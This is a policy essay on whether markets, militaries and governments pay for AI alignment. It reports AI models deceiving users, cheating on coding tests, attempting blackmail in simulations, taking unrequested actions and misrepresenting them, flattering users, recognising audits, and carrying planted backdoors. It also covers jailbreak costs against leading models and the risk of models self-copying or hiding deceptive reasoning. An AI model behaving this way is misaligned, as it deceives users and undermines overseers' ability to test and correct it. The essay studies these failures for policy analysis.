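| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2 above 0.4 | No separate finding |
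| xAI | Grok 4 not among the four worst overall, but third worst for deceiving users | Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users |

Most newer models did better than the ones they replaced. In *Alignment is not solved*, the post Rinehart relies on, Leike recalls being nervous enough in early 2025 to write an internal memo, because models were cheating on programming tests, lying, and attempting blackmail in simulations. Anthropic then added some training data aimed at blackmail and related behaviour, and from Sonnet 4.5 onwards the rate of such behaviour in its tests fell to roughly zero. If fixes take this little work, even weak commercial pressure might be enough to produce them.

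Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether" without saying why, but the January audit suggests a reason. Grok 4 took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when the user asked, and it combined the two more often than any other model in the audit. Its age may explain part of the gap, since it came out in July 2025, months before the two leaders. The result is still a problem for Rinehart's account, because xAI competes with the same rivals for many of the same customers, so competition alone cannot explain why it did worse. Leike's memo also fits the account poorly. It suggests that Anthropic acted at least partly because its researchers were alarmed, and it doesn't mention customers asking for the change. OpenAI and Google improved at around the same time, which fits the account better. The audits show that alignment scores improved during a period of fierce competition,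 but not that competition caused the improvement.

### When the score becomes the target

A measure tends to become less reliable once people try to raise their scores on it, a problem usually called Goodhart's law. An alignment score could become misleading if developers train away only the behaviours it covers, or if models learn to recognise a test and behave well only during it.

Models' ability to recognize audits is a real problem. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) used a "realism win rate" to measure how easily Petri audits can be told apart from genuine use. The rate averaged 4.6 percent in audits for cheating on tasks, and giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code raised it to 32.8 percent. The cheating rate did not change significantly, which is reassuring, because a model that had been holding back when it recognized an audit should have cheated more in the realistic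 ones.

Anthropic found much the same when it made Petri's situations more realistic. Claude models mentioned being in a test about half as often, while misaligned behaviour stayed broadly level for most models. Anthropic also removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, and Leike reports that the model became less suspicious and less misaligned. He concludes that test awareness explains only a small part of the progress, though he speaks only for Anthropic's models. These findings depend largely on models writing down their suspicions, so a model that recognised a test without saying so would be harder to catch.

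There is more evidence for the narrower worry that developers fix what the tests cover. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios, but when they looked for problems elsewhere, they found four new kinds, including the sabotage described above. Rinehart would point out that this is partly how research should go. But a buyer who relied on the old blackmail score would not have learned about the new failures.

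The steep improvement of 2025 has not continued steadily. Anthropic judged its 2026 model Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in tests of behaviour, and called the later Mythos 5.1 a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour. Changes this small might mean little, but they make it risky to project the 2025 trend forward, which Rinehart was careful not to do.

Anthropic has since handed Petri to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, so that people outside the company will trust its results. Anthropic also announced an add-on that runs audits with the same instructions and software that a model would have in real use. Both changes should make the test more useful to buyers, but they don't resolve Leike's larger worry about more capable models. Researchers can still read and understand what today's models do. With a much more capable model, he writes, improving the score would feel like "hill-climbing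 on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

So even the optimists expect a lot of work that no current score would reward. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, an informal assessment from March 2026, says alignment is improving along with capability, but too slowly for the higher stakes. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks the risk of an existential catastrophe from misalignment could fall to 7 percent given international coordination and heavy investment in safety. He calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try". If he is right, a market that pays for only part of the effort leaves a lot of avoidable risk.

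### What buyers have rewarded and tolerated

Some faults survive because customers like them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. The model began to flatter users and endorse foolish or harmful ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up ratings, and that people in small trials had liked the new version. This was an example of sycophancy, the weakness of RLHF mentioned in the previous section. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (Gleave, 2025) lists sycophancy bad enough to force rollbacks among that year's main failures.

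Supporters of the commercial argument can point out that public ridicule made OpenAI act faster than any regulator could have. Critics can reply that the signals a company would normally treat as demand were misleading, and that this flattery was blatant enough for people to share screenshots of it, whereas a slightly flattering model might have kept more of its users.

Business customers can want bad behaviour too. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, the paying customer was the founder of a failing start-up, who asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to tidy a spreadsheet by removing a $35,000 payment to himself. The model did so and helped him send investors a misleading figure, though it later refused to falsify board minutes.

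Hallucination, when a model states something false as fact, ought to be an easier case, since nearly every customer dislikes it and anyone can look up the scores. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it should admit ignorance. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

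A model's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it either gets wrong or declines. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 50 percent. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for its Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51 percent in September, on an earlier version of the test, although Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it the same overall ability score as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

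Competition may well be pushing these rates down. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92 percent, and Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra improved on that without losing accuracy. But customers evidently tolerate a wide range of rates. Many of them buy a model to write code, which they can run to see if it works, and care less about how it handles obscure facts.

The differences are wider still in safeguards against misuse. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the trial, and FAR.AI estimated that breaking either would cost more than $14,000. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300, and breaking xAI's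 Grok 4.5 cost $58. These figures cover only the attacks that FAR.AI tried, so even the models that withstood them may be vulnerable to others.

Defences already exist for every weakness FAR.AI found, and other developers use them in their products. The weaker companies could therefore have done better without any new research, but their customers had not forced them to. Most of those customers were in no danger, because the victims of an attack would usually be other people (see "Losses that a company would not bear"). Attackers can also choose the weakest model available, so a company that spends heavily on safeguards protects the public less than it would if its rivals did the same.

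The 2026 results give buyers little reason to infer from one good safety result that a model is probably sound in general. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did well against FAR.AI's attacks, also had that 92 percent hallucination rate. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, caught it cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tried in the same environment. Earlier results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* show that Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Grok models are just as uneven.

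| Model | Good results | Bad results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Withstood every attack in FAR.AI's trial | 92% hallucination rate; cheated most often in METR's tests |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best overall score for factual reliability in Artificial Analysis' earlier results | Failed for under $300 in FAR.AI's trial; secretly interfered in 11 of 20 simulated runs |
| Grok (three versions) | Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate in the same results; Grok 4.3 interfered least often in Lynch and colleagues' simulation | Grok 4.5 failed for $58 in FAR.AI's trial |

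Of these qualities, ordinary customers are most likely to check factual accuracy, which is a poor guide to the others. A developer that responds perfectly to its customers could improve accuracy every year without improving the other qualities.

### The business of interpretability

Interpretability could let someone check a model's hidden tendencies before they cause harm. Investors have started to back companies that sell it. The best known is Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up whose tools let customers find the internal patterns behind a model's behaviour and strengthen or weaken them. It raised $50 million in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors, and another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its customers want models that make fewer mistakes, and some scientists want to find out what a model trained on DNA has learned about biology.

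That is a substantial sum for a field that was almost entirely academic a few years ago, and it supports Rosenblatt's view that alignment research can be profitable. But investors are betting on future sales. A customer who wants to know why a model misread a contract may be happy with a tool that cannot detect a model trying to deceive its developers.

People in AI safety disagree about whether AI companies fund their own interpretability teams for commercial reasons. Those who think so argue that interpretability has outgrown other kinds of alignment research because it could make models more capable, while approaches that are harder to sell have lacked staff and funding.

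Sceptics answer that nobody has yet used interpretability to produce a major gain in capability that would not have happened anyway. For example, adjusting a model through its internal features has not clearly beaten simpler ways of steering it. They think the field is popular because it offers well-defined projects with quick feedback, and because academics respect it. It also teaches young researchers skills they can later use in very well-paid engineering jobs. One sceptic guesses that the direct commercial case explains less than half of what companies spend on safety teams that work on preventing an AI takeover. The rest would have to come from other motives, such as attracting talented staff, looking responsible to regulators, and a sincere fear of the technology.

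The sceptics have the stronger case about the past, since commercial gains from interpretability have been so hard to find. But their answer weakens the strong version of the market argument. If companies have paid for interpretability mainly out of conviction or to help recruitment, the size of their teams is poor evidence of what customers will pay for, and a company under financial pressure could cut those teams without losing many sales. Better tools may change this by making interpretability more useful for fixing products, but the extra money would then go first to the faults that customers report.

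## Government and the military as buyers of alignment

Governments and their militaries should be the customers most likely to pay for the alignment work that private buyers overlook. A company that uses AI to process invoices may never encounter its model's worst fault, but a military has to assume that an enemy is looking for that fault and will wait for a war to exploit it. Governments also employ their own testers and have experienced rare, fatal failures of other machines.

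### What a military needs

CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on alignment in national security, describes two of those failures. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let a Scud missile through, and 28 American soldiers died in Dhahran. In 2003 Patriot systems shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. Accidents like these led to decades of spending on testing, which worked reasonably well because engineers could trace the rules in conventional software. A neural network has no such rules, because its behaviour comes from as many as trillions of numbers learned in training.

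Misalignment also differs from ordinary unreliability, which lessens as a system becomes more capable. If a targeting system has learned to look for the wrong things, making it more capable helps it find more of them. The paper gives the example of an agent that researchers trained to reach a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the course. The agent would have scored perfectly on every test with the coin there, but when the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right.

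Conditions change often in combat, and the enemy causes some of the changes on purpose. A military therefore needs a system that behaves in the field as it did in testing, which is harder to establish when the model can recognise tests. In some of Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often.

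A military system must also resist tampering. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes several kinds of attack. Attackers can extract secrets that a model memorised in training, especially ones with unusual wording, such as a proprietary blueprint. They can also write prompts that get past the model's safeguards, and somebody may have planted a backdoor in it. CNAS notes that Anthropic researchers have built models in which hidden triggers set off harmful behaviour, and that these models passed standard safety tests and kept the behaviour through further safety training.

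The FAS memo recommends interpretability as a defence. Developers can already edit a model's knowledge or make it forget something dangerous, but this often damages its other abilities. A better understanding of how the model stores knowledge might reduce that damage. However, the memo cites AI companies' estimates that reliably understanding a model's internals could take five to ten years, as well as forecasts of human-level systems as early as 2027. An official who has to choose before models are reliably understood can either deploy a powerful system that nobody understands or wait while others go ahead. FAS also acknowledges that some researchers doubt interpretability will work, and wants testing and control measures alongside it.

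Commercial developers have worked for years on getting models to follow instructions, but they have mostly trained them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and military work can call for the opposite of each. A model may have to withhold information from a user without clearance, deceive an adversary or help with the use of force. It must do these things only with proper authority, and the behavior must not spread to other situations. CNAS considers this a much harder problem than ordinary alignment. The Pentagon therefore can't simply buy the alignment that consumers have already paid for, which is a reason to think its money could fund new alignment work.

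### What trust is worth to the buyer

CNAS expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on military AI. Agencies now keep models in restricted roles, with limited data and no authority to carry out decisions. Agencies lose more from these restrictions as the models improve.

A small calculation shows how this could create demand. Let B be the benefit per mission of giving a system wider access, D the damage from a serious failure, and p the chance of such a failure on each mission. Wider access is worthwhile if

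B > pD, or equivalently p < B/D.

Suppose access saves $10,000 per mission and a serious failure would cost $10 million (both figures are invented). The agency should grant access only if p, the chance of such a failure on a mission, is below 1 in 1,000. If p is actually 1 in 100, the agency forgoes $10,000 per mission that better alignment would have saved, and over many missions that adds up to a sizable research budget.

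The agency also has to know what p is. After n trials without a failure, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that p is below 3/n, so showing that p is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. This estimate holds only if the trials resemble real missions and the model behaves the same way in both. Interpretability would be valuable because it could provide evidence that doesn't come from counting trials.

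This kind of demand covers some failures that private customers ignore. CNAS worries most about models that copy themselves to outside computers and models that quietly bias the AI systems they help build, because either failure could be impossible to reverse. National security agencies may face self-copying models first, since they are the most likely to use models with the strongest hacking skills. The paper recommends exercises in which a red team plays a model working against its operators, to test whether the safeguards would catch it.

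All this assumes that the buyer will wait for the evidence, and the Pentagon has said it may not. Its January 2026 AI strategy, which CNAS quotes, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June committed the government to giving national security staff the most capable models "without delay". Scharre (2026), a CNAS executive, thinks the emphasis on speed is right but the work of checking AI systems will need to catch up.

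The strategy's position is defensible because a slow military can lose people too, and officials may reasonably set a higher limit on p when the alternative is an outdated system. But a buyer who says in advance that imperfect alignment is acceptable gives sellers less reason to improve it.

Congress has moved slightly in the other direction. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models and to set up a senior committee on advanced AI. It also requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before buying them. These duties fall on the government rather than developers, so they are compatible with the market argument. They could also help officials tell trustworthy models from those that only appear trustworthy.

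### What the Action Plan recommends

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 accepts the basic case for alignment research. It warns, in a passage quoted by Breaking Defense, that unpredictable models "can make it challenging to use advanced AI in defense" and other work where lives are at stake. The plan's main remedy is a programme on interpretability, control and robustness against attack, led by DARPA with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI. The plan also proposes hackathons for outside experts. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, notes that it calls for the government's next research strategy to cover the same three subjects.

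The plan's support for this research was a substantial concession, coming five months after Vance's Paris speech. It justifies the research as a way to get more use out of AI, which is close to Rosenblatt's reasoning. But the plan couldn't appropriate money and didn't specify a budget for the programme.

### What the government has funded

The programme became AI Forge. In January 2026 DARPA brought together eight frontier companies and AI chiefs from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies to agree on the problems. The result, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), sets out fifteen research challenges for universities.

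Several of the challenges are alignment problems on any definition. One is to build models that recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask a person when the stakes are high. Another is to contain agents that may not be trustworthy, and a third is to find ways to estimate the risk of rare catastrophic failures in systems that can tell when they are being tested. Other challenges have more to do with deploying AI quickly. One of these is to make models' learning after deployment secure, on the premise that its benefits outweigh its risks.

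The report's explanation of why the government should pay is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the market argument. According to DARPA, these problems "lack immediate commercial payoff", so private industry doesn't concentrate on them and they remain "underfunded and under-explored". Matthew Marge, the programme's manager, added in DARPA's announcement that the work needs both massive scale and deep research, which neither companies nor universities can easily supply alone. DARPA does hope to reduce the risk enough for companies to invest later. That fits Rosenblatt's solar analogy, in which the state pays while the technology is still a poor investment.

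AI Forge offers modest sums. Marge's letter to universities, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026), described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, including overheads but not computing costs, according to GovSignals' website for participants, *About AI Forge*. In late August the site listed 129 institutions, no active projects and no published results. DARPA's *AI Forge* programme page still listed no awards in October. By late November the organisers had set out challenges for a second round, with a new strand on how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change (GovSignals, *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*).

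If all 129 institutions won a project at the first round's cap, the awards would total about $194 million, not counting computing. That is slightly less than the maximum value of one of the contracts the Pentagon was negotiating with individual AI companies in late 2025. The actual total will be far lower because only selected teams get an award.

DARPA wants recipients to release their work under permissive open-source licences, so one award can improve every developer's models. This addresses one of the market's weaknesses, which is that companies worry about rivals benefiting from research they paid for. Chinese developers will presumably benefit too, which is odd for a programme that Washington justifies by national advantage, though perhaps good for safety.

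CAISI's funding is easier to trace. The House Committee on Appropriations' *Advancing American Strength* (2026) announced the spending law that Trump signed on 23 January 2026, which covers CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to Federal Budget IQ, the agreement behind the law directs at least $55 million to NIST's AI research, including "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI.

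For 2027 the administration has proposed raising CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026). The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $844 million to $729 million. CAISI's proposed duties include testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, studying Chinese models and promoting the worldwide adoption of American AI. Alignment is not on the list, although CNAS had recommended in March that CAISI add it. In June a House committee advanced a bill to give CAISI a basis in law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

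| Measure | Status | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA-led programme in the Action Plan | Recommended in July 2025; became AI Forge | No sum in the plan |
| AI Forge projects | First round opened in 2026; no awards listed by October | Up to $1.5 million each, plus computing |
| NIST's AI research, 2026 | Appropriated | At least $55 million |
| CAISI's share of that | Appropriated | Up to $10 million |
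| CAISI, 2027 | Requested | $28 million |
| Grants, prizes and tax credits for interpretability | Recommended by FAS | No sum named |
| Direct funding and contract requirements | Recommended by Rosenblatt and Berg | No sum named |

CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November, reports that the Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its staff now report informally to the White House. Some people think this could bring the centre more money and prominence, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry.

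The most damaging change for private buyers is that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. A public tester could supply the trusted measure that the market for lemons lacks, but only if customers can see its results.

Other federal science funding is much larger but does little for alignment. Congress gave the NSF $8.75 billion for 2026 after the administration had proposed cutting the agency's budget by more than half, according to ASME's *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations*, but that money covers every field the NSF supports. In July the White House pledged $5 billion for using AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Overall federal research funding is due to fall in 2027.

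Spending on weapons gives a better idea of the military's priorities. At a Senate hearing in May, Senator Joni Ernst said that the budget of the Pentagon's group for drones and other autonomous systems would rise from $225 million in 2026 to $55 billion in 2027. The $55 billion is also a request, and is about 2,000 times what the administration wants for CAISI. Buying drones costs more than testing software, but Ernst also said that AI targeting was being added to these weapons faster than the Pentagon had anticipated in its rules on autonomous weapons, The Cipher Brief reported. If military need automatically led to spending on alignment, one would expect to see that spending here.

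### The December 2025 op-ed

Rosenblatt and Berg complained about the same imbalance before most of these figures existed. They argued in The Wall Street Journal (2025) on 1 December that the Pentagon was buying raw AI power with no comparable investment in making the systems steerable and secure. It was then negotiating AI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

Rosenblatt and Berg argue for direct funding and contract requirements by comparing alignment to cryptography and semiconductor security, which the government funded because market incentives didn't match defence needs. They want systems whose objectives stay stable over long operations and whose reasoning people can follow through complicated decisions, and they say the problems of building them "lack commercial importance". They also propose research zones on federal land with alignment requirements built in from the start.

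In the same article, Rosenblatt and Berg maintain that alignment research accelerates capabilities. The two claims are compatible only if they refer to different research. Companies have adopted the methods that quickly become profitable, and most of what Rosenblatt and Berg want is either further from a product or useful mainly to buyers who face adversaries, such as the military. Companies would then stop funding alignment research at about the point where it begins to address the military's problems.

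A defender of the strong version could answer that the Pentagon is part of the market, so its contract requirements are just customer demand. If it needs tamper-proof models and will buy only those, companies will compete to make them, as aircraft makers compete to meet a specification.

The answer works for features the customer can check, such as a fighter jet's turning circle, but nobody can yet measure whether a model has stable long-term objectives. The FAS memo runs into this problem when it proposes that agencies favour interpretable systems by counting a lack of understanding as a cost. For instance, an agency might add $3 million to the price of an opaque model so that a clearer one could win with a higher bid. The agency would need a ranking of interpretability, and FAS admits that defining one is difficult at present and that standard measures may be premature.

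A bad test could waste money and also encourage developers to hide their models' deception. Reasoning models sometimes write in their working that they intend to deceive. CNAS warns that if procurement officers reject models for such passages, developers may train models to leave them out, making the deception harder to catch.

Rosenblatt and Berg, CNAS and DARPA all conclude that companies underinvest in this work. None of them is disinterested. Rosenblatt runs AE Studio, which does the kind of research he wants funded, DARPA was explaining the need for its own programme, and Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, supported the CNAS paper. But all three want the United States to adopt military AI, and none has an obvious interest in making American companies look careless. Their agreement is a reason to doubt that defence demand will solve the problem without deliberate funding.

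### Whose intentions should the model follow?

The definition of alignment does not resolve disagreements between a model's developer and its user. One such disagreement became public in February 2026. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop either limit.

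The department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, told CNBC in March that Claude would "pollute" the defence supply chain. He objected to the policy preferences that Anthropic trains into the model. Meanwhile, OpenAI had published its own agreement with the department. The agreement allowed use for all lawful purposes but listed limits similar to Anthropic's, which it tied to existing law and to safety systems that OpenAI would run itself.

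Suppose an intelligence analyst asks a model to combine location records from commercial data brokers into profiles of thousands of Americans. A model aligned with the state's orders would build them, while one aligned with Anthropic's limits would refuse, even if every record was bought legally. A model aligned with the law would have to work out whether this use is legal, which may depend on facts it doesn't have and on questions no court has settled.

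The government's case begins with authority: voters choose the people who command the armed forces, and Congress and the courts constrain them, while nobody elected Anthropic. A commander also can't plan an operation around a model that might refuse partway through because of a rule its maker wrote. To the commander, that refusal is a failure of alignment. A commentary in Fortune (2026) goes further, arguing that the United States builds its own ships and designs its own weapons, and likewise shouldn't outsource the foundations of its security in AI. It suggests that the government favour systems whose workings it can inspect and modify.

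Anthropic's case rests partly on Amodei's argument that current models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, which a developer is in a good position to judge. He also argued that the law had not caught up with what AI can do in surveillance. Laws that allow officials to buy scattered records were written when no one could combine them into a picture of the whole population. Commercial freedom is also at stake, since a supplier can usually decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and the customer can go elsewhere.

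Both sides could say that they wanted the model to obey the law, but that would not resolve their dispute. If the model accepts an official's assurance that an order is legal, it is following orders. If it judges legality itself, it relies on what its developer taught it about law, and it will sometimes refuse an order that a court would have upheld. CNAS reports that developers are moving towards written specifications that rank the authorities a model should follow. The dispute was largely about who should write that ranking.

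The government's case seems stronger on who should decide military policy than on how it then treated Anthropic. Anthropic had no good claim to a permanent veto over that policy, but the department could have bought from another company without labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026), by the first chief risk officer of the National Security Agency, compares the friction with the loss of trust after Edward Snowden leaked the agency's secrets in 2013. Developers also have a reason to keep quiet about their models' limits if they fear punishment for admitting them.

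Pushing out a leading supplier over the dispute also leaves agencies with fewer independent models to check against each other. *Off Target* advises agencies with sensitive uses to buy from at least two independent developers, because one company's model can check another's work and a hidden flaw is less likely to affect both.

The episode is mixed evidence of demand for alignment. A company that insisted on its own limits lost favour with a very large customer, while OpenAI kept some limits and got an agreement. Neither outcome depended on how well anyone could detect a sleeper agent or predict a model's behaviour in the field. Michael and Amodei would presumably both want research on those problems, whichever of them wrote the model's instructions. So far the government has offered universities up to $1.5 million per project to do that research.

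## Whether rivalry with China favours safety

The US government has spent little on alignment so far, but supporters of the commercial argument expect competition with China to change that. They predict that the country with more trustworthy AI will be able to use it sooner, in hospitals and power grids as well as weapons, and to sell it to foreign buyers who would hesitate over a riskier product. Rivalry would then give both countries a reason to fund alignment.

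Many people in AI safety predict the reverse. A government or company that is afraid of falling behind looks for something to cut, and safety work is an easy choice because nobody misses a test until something goes wrong. The two predictions differ on things that outsiders can check:

| | If trust is an advantage | If fear dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Alignment spending grows with the rivalry, and officials call it a source of national strength | Money goes to chips, data centres and capability |
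| Release timing | Developers hold a model back until they finish testing it | Developers release sooner, and test less, when a rival is close |
| Exports | Foreign buyers pay more for the safer model | Foreign buyers choose on price and performance |

### Trustworthy AI as a national advantage

In *AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control*, published in The Wall Street Journal in June 2025, Rosenblatt (2025) argued that China already understands the value of alignment. He wrote that Beijing's national AI plan ties the controllability of AI to geopolitical power, and that China had just set up an $8.2 billion fund for "AI control research". In his view, whoever makes the next alignment breakthrough will dominate the AI economy, so Washington and American companies should race to fund alignment research.

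His examples don't support this very well. One is Ernie, which Baidu designed to follow "core socialist values" and which reportedly beat ChatGPT on some Chinese-language tasks. A model can repeat the party line and still cheat on a task or hide a mistake. If Beijing counts that kind of obedience as control, a large Chinese budget for control may go mostly to censorship and do little for alignment.

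DeepSeek's R1 is another example. Rosenblatt told City Journal that R1 strongly reinforced the idea of a negative alignment tax, because DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning and got better results in maths. But CAISI later tried a common technique for getting past safeguards on an updated R1. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, reports that the model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. R1 made DeepSeek famous even though it wasn't safe, which fits the second prediction better than the first.

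Rosenblatt argued more persuasively in that interview that Western companies could build on a free Chinese model that contains a sleeper agent and would have no way to find out. A country that could prove its own models had no such hidden behaviours would have something valuable to sell, but no country can prove this at present.

Brian Jackson of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, makes a more careful version of the argument. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), he separates the sprint to build advanced AI from the marathon of using it afterwards. He expects accidents, misuse and disruption to become a normal part of using AI. He argues that the winner of the marathon will be the country that benefits most after accounting for these harms, which may not be the country that won the sprint.

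He illustrates this with a runner-up that gets the technology later but has costs 5 percent lower. Let both countries gain b a year from AI, let the leader lose c a year to incidents, and let the runner-up start T years late. After t years the runner-up is ahead in total if

(b − 0.95c)(t − T) > (b − c)t,

which rearranges to

t > T(b − 0.95c) / 0.05c.

Suppose AI brings each country $100 billion a year and the runner-up starts five years late. These figures are invented, because Jackson gives no amounts. If incidents cost the leader $98 billion a year, the runner-up overtakes it after about seven years, only two years after starting. If they cost the leader $50 billion a year, the runner-up needs 105 years to overtake it. If they cost $102 billion a year, the leader loses money every year while the runner-up makes a small profit.

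A small advantage in managing risk therefore decides the contest only when the damage from AI is almost as large as the benefits. Jackson accepts that resilience matters more as the risks get worse. But a government that expects modest accidents, as governments in a race tend to, could read the same formula as a reason to develop AI faster.

Resilience also differs from alignment. Jackson thinks resilience depends less on how developers build models than on how people use them, and he compares it to firebreaks and fire brigades that keep a small blaze from spreading. A country could become much more resilient without funding any research into whether its models deceive people.

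Jackson also looked for his idea in national strategies and barely found it. America's AI Action Plan, China's latest five-year plan and China's "AI+" programme for spreading the technology through its economy all include measures against AI risk, but none presents the general ability to manage that risk as a source of national advantage. The closest is a line in the American plan about leading the world in evaluating the national security risks of frontier models. Otherwise, that plan is for the United States to win through fast development and deployment.

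### Fear of falling behind

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the rivalry was already leading officials on both sides to set aside concerns about powerful AI, including misaligned superintelligence. The passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fear Drives the AI 'Cold War' Between America and China* describes both countries as driven as much by fear as by hope.

Anthropic argues in a May 2026 paper that when Chinese developers are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing. Governments may also hesitate to require more of these companies for fear of losing ground. Anthropic therefore wants the United States to widen its lead through tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. It thinks these measures could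 secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that safety talks with China would go best with such a lead.

AI companies have an obvious interest in this sort of advice. According to Transformer, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration telling him that America "Must Win the AI War". Anthropic would also benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. Still, a company gains little by admitting that its own industry would skimp on testing under pressure, so the prediction deserves some weight. The remedy is less convincing, because a lead over China gives American companies time for safety work only if they don't use it up racing one another (see "How racing changes the choice to spend on safety").

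The lead is now well short of 12 months, at least in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reports that the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

Foreign buyers have shown little preference for safety. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee in April that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Developers from Japan to Africa build on them because they are capable and cost little or nothing. Some in Silicon Valley do too, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Yet Chan reports that Chinese models lag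 behind American ones in basic safety features. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and describes their prices as designed to undercut American competitors.

Downloads are a poor measure of what people will pay for, though. American companies earn far more from their models, and Anthropic argues that businesses have been slower to adopt the Chinese ones. Some of those businesses may choose American models because they trust them more. But the American models also perform better, and these figures don't show how much each reason matters.

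### What safety rules would cost

In November 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander tried to work out how much of the American lead over China safety laws would use up. The laws he had in mind, including California's SB 53, mostly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they find. His estimate, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, went like this:

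1. The United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, which is worth a lead of one to two years.
2. METR and Apollo Research, another nonprofit that tests models, have budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million. A large company might spend $25 million on similar work.
3. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the testing would add about a thousandth.
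4. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the true figure to about 1 percent.
5. The next set of demands, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips, might add another 1 percent.

With 2 percent added to the cost of training, the tenfold advantage becomes

10 / 1.02 ≈ 9.8.

Alexander compares this with the effect of chip sales. According to projections he cites from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and about 10 times as much at the usual rate of smuggling. If Washington allowed Nvidia to sell China its advanced chips, the United States could add only about twice as much. He points out that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including Sacks, have also wanted looser export controls.

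He even doubts that safety rules would slow America down overall. SB 53 makes companies disclose how they protect their unreleased models from theft, which also helps keep out Chinese spies, and tracking chips would make them harder to smuggle. Modest rules now might prevent a small disaster that would frighten Congress into passing much harsher rules.

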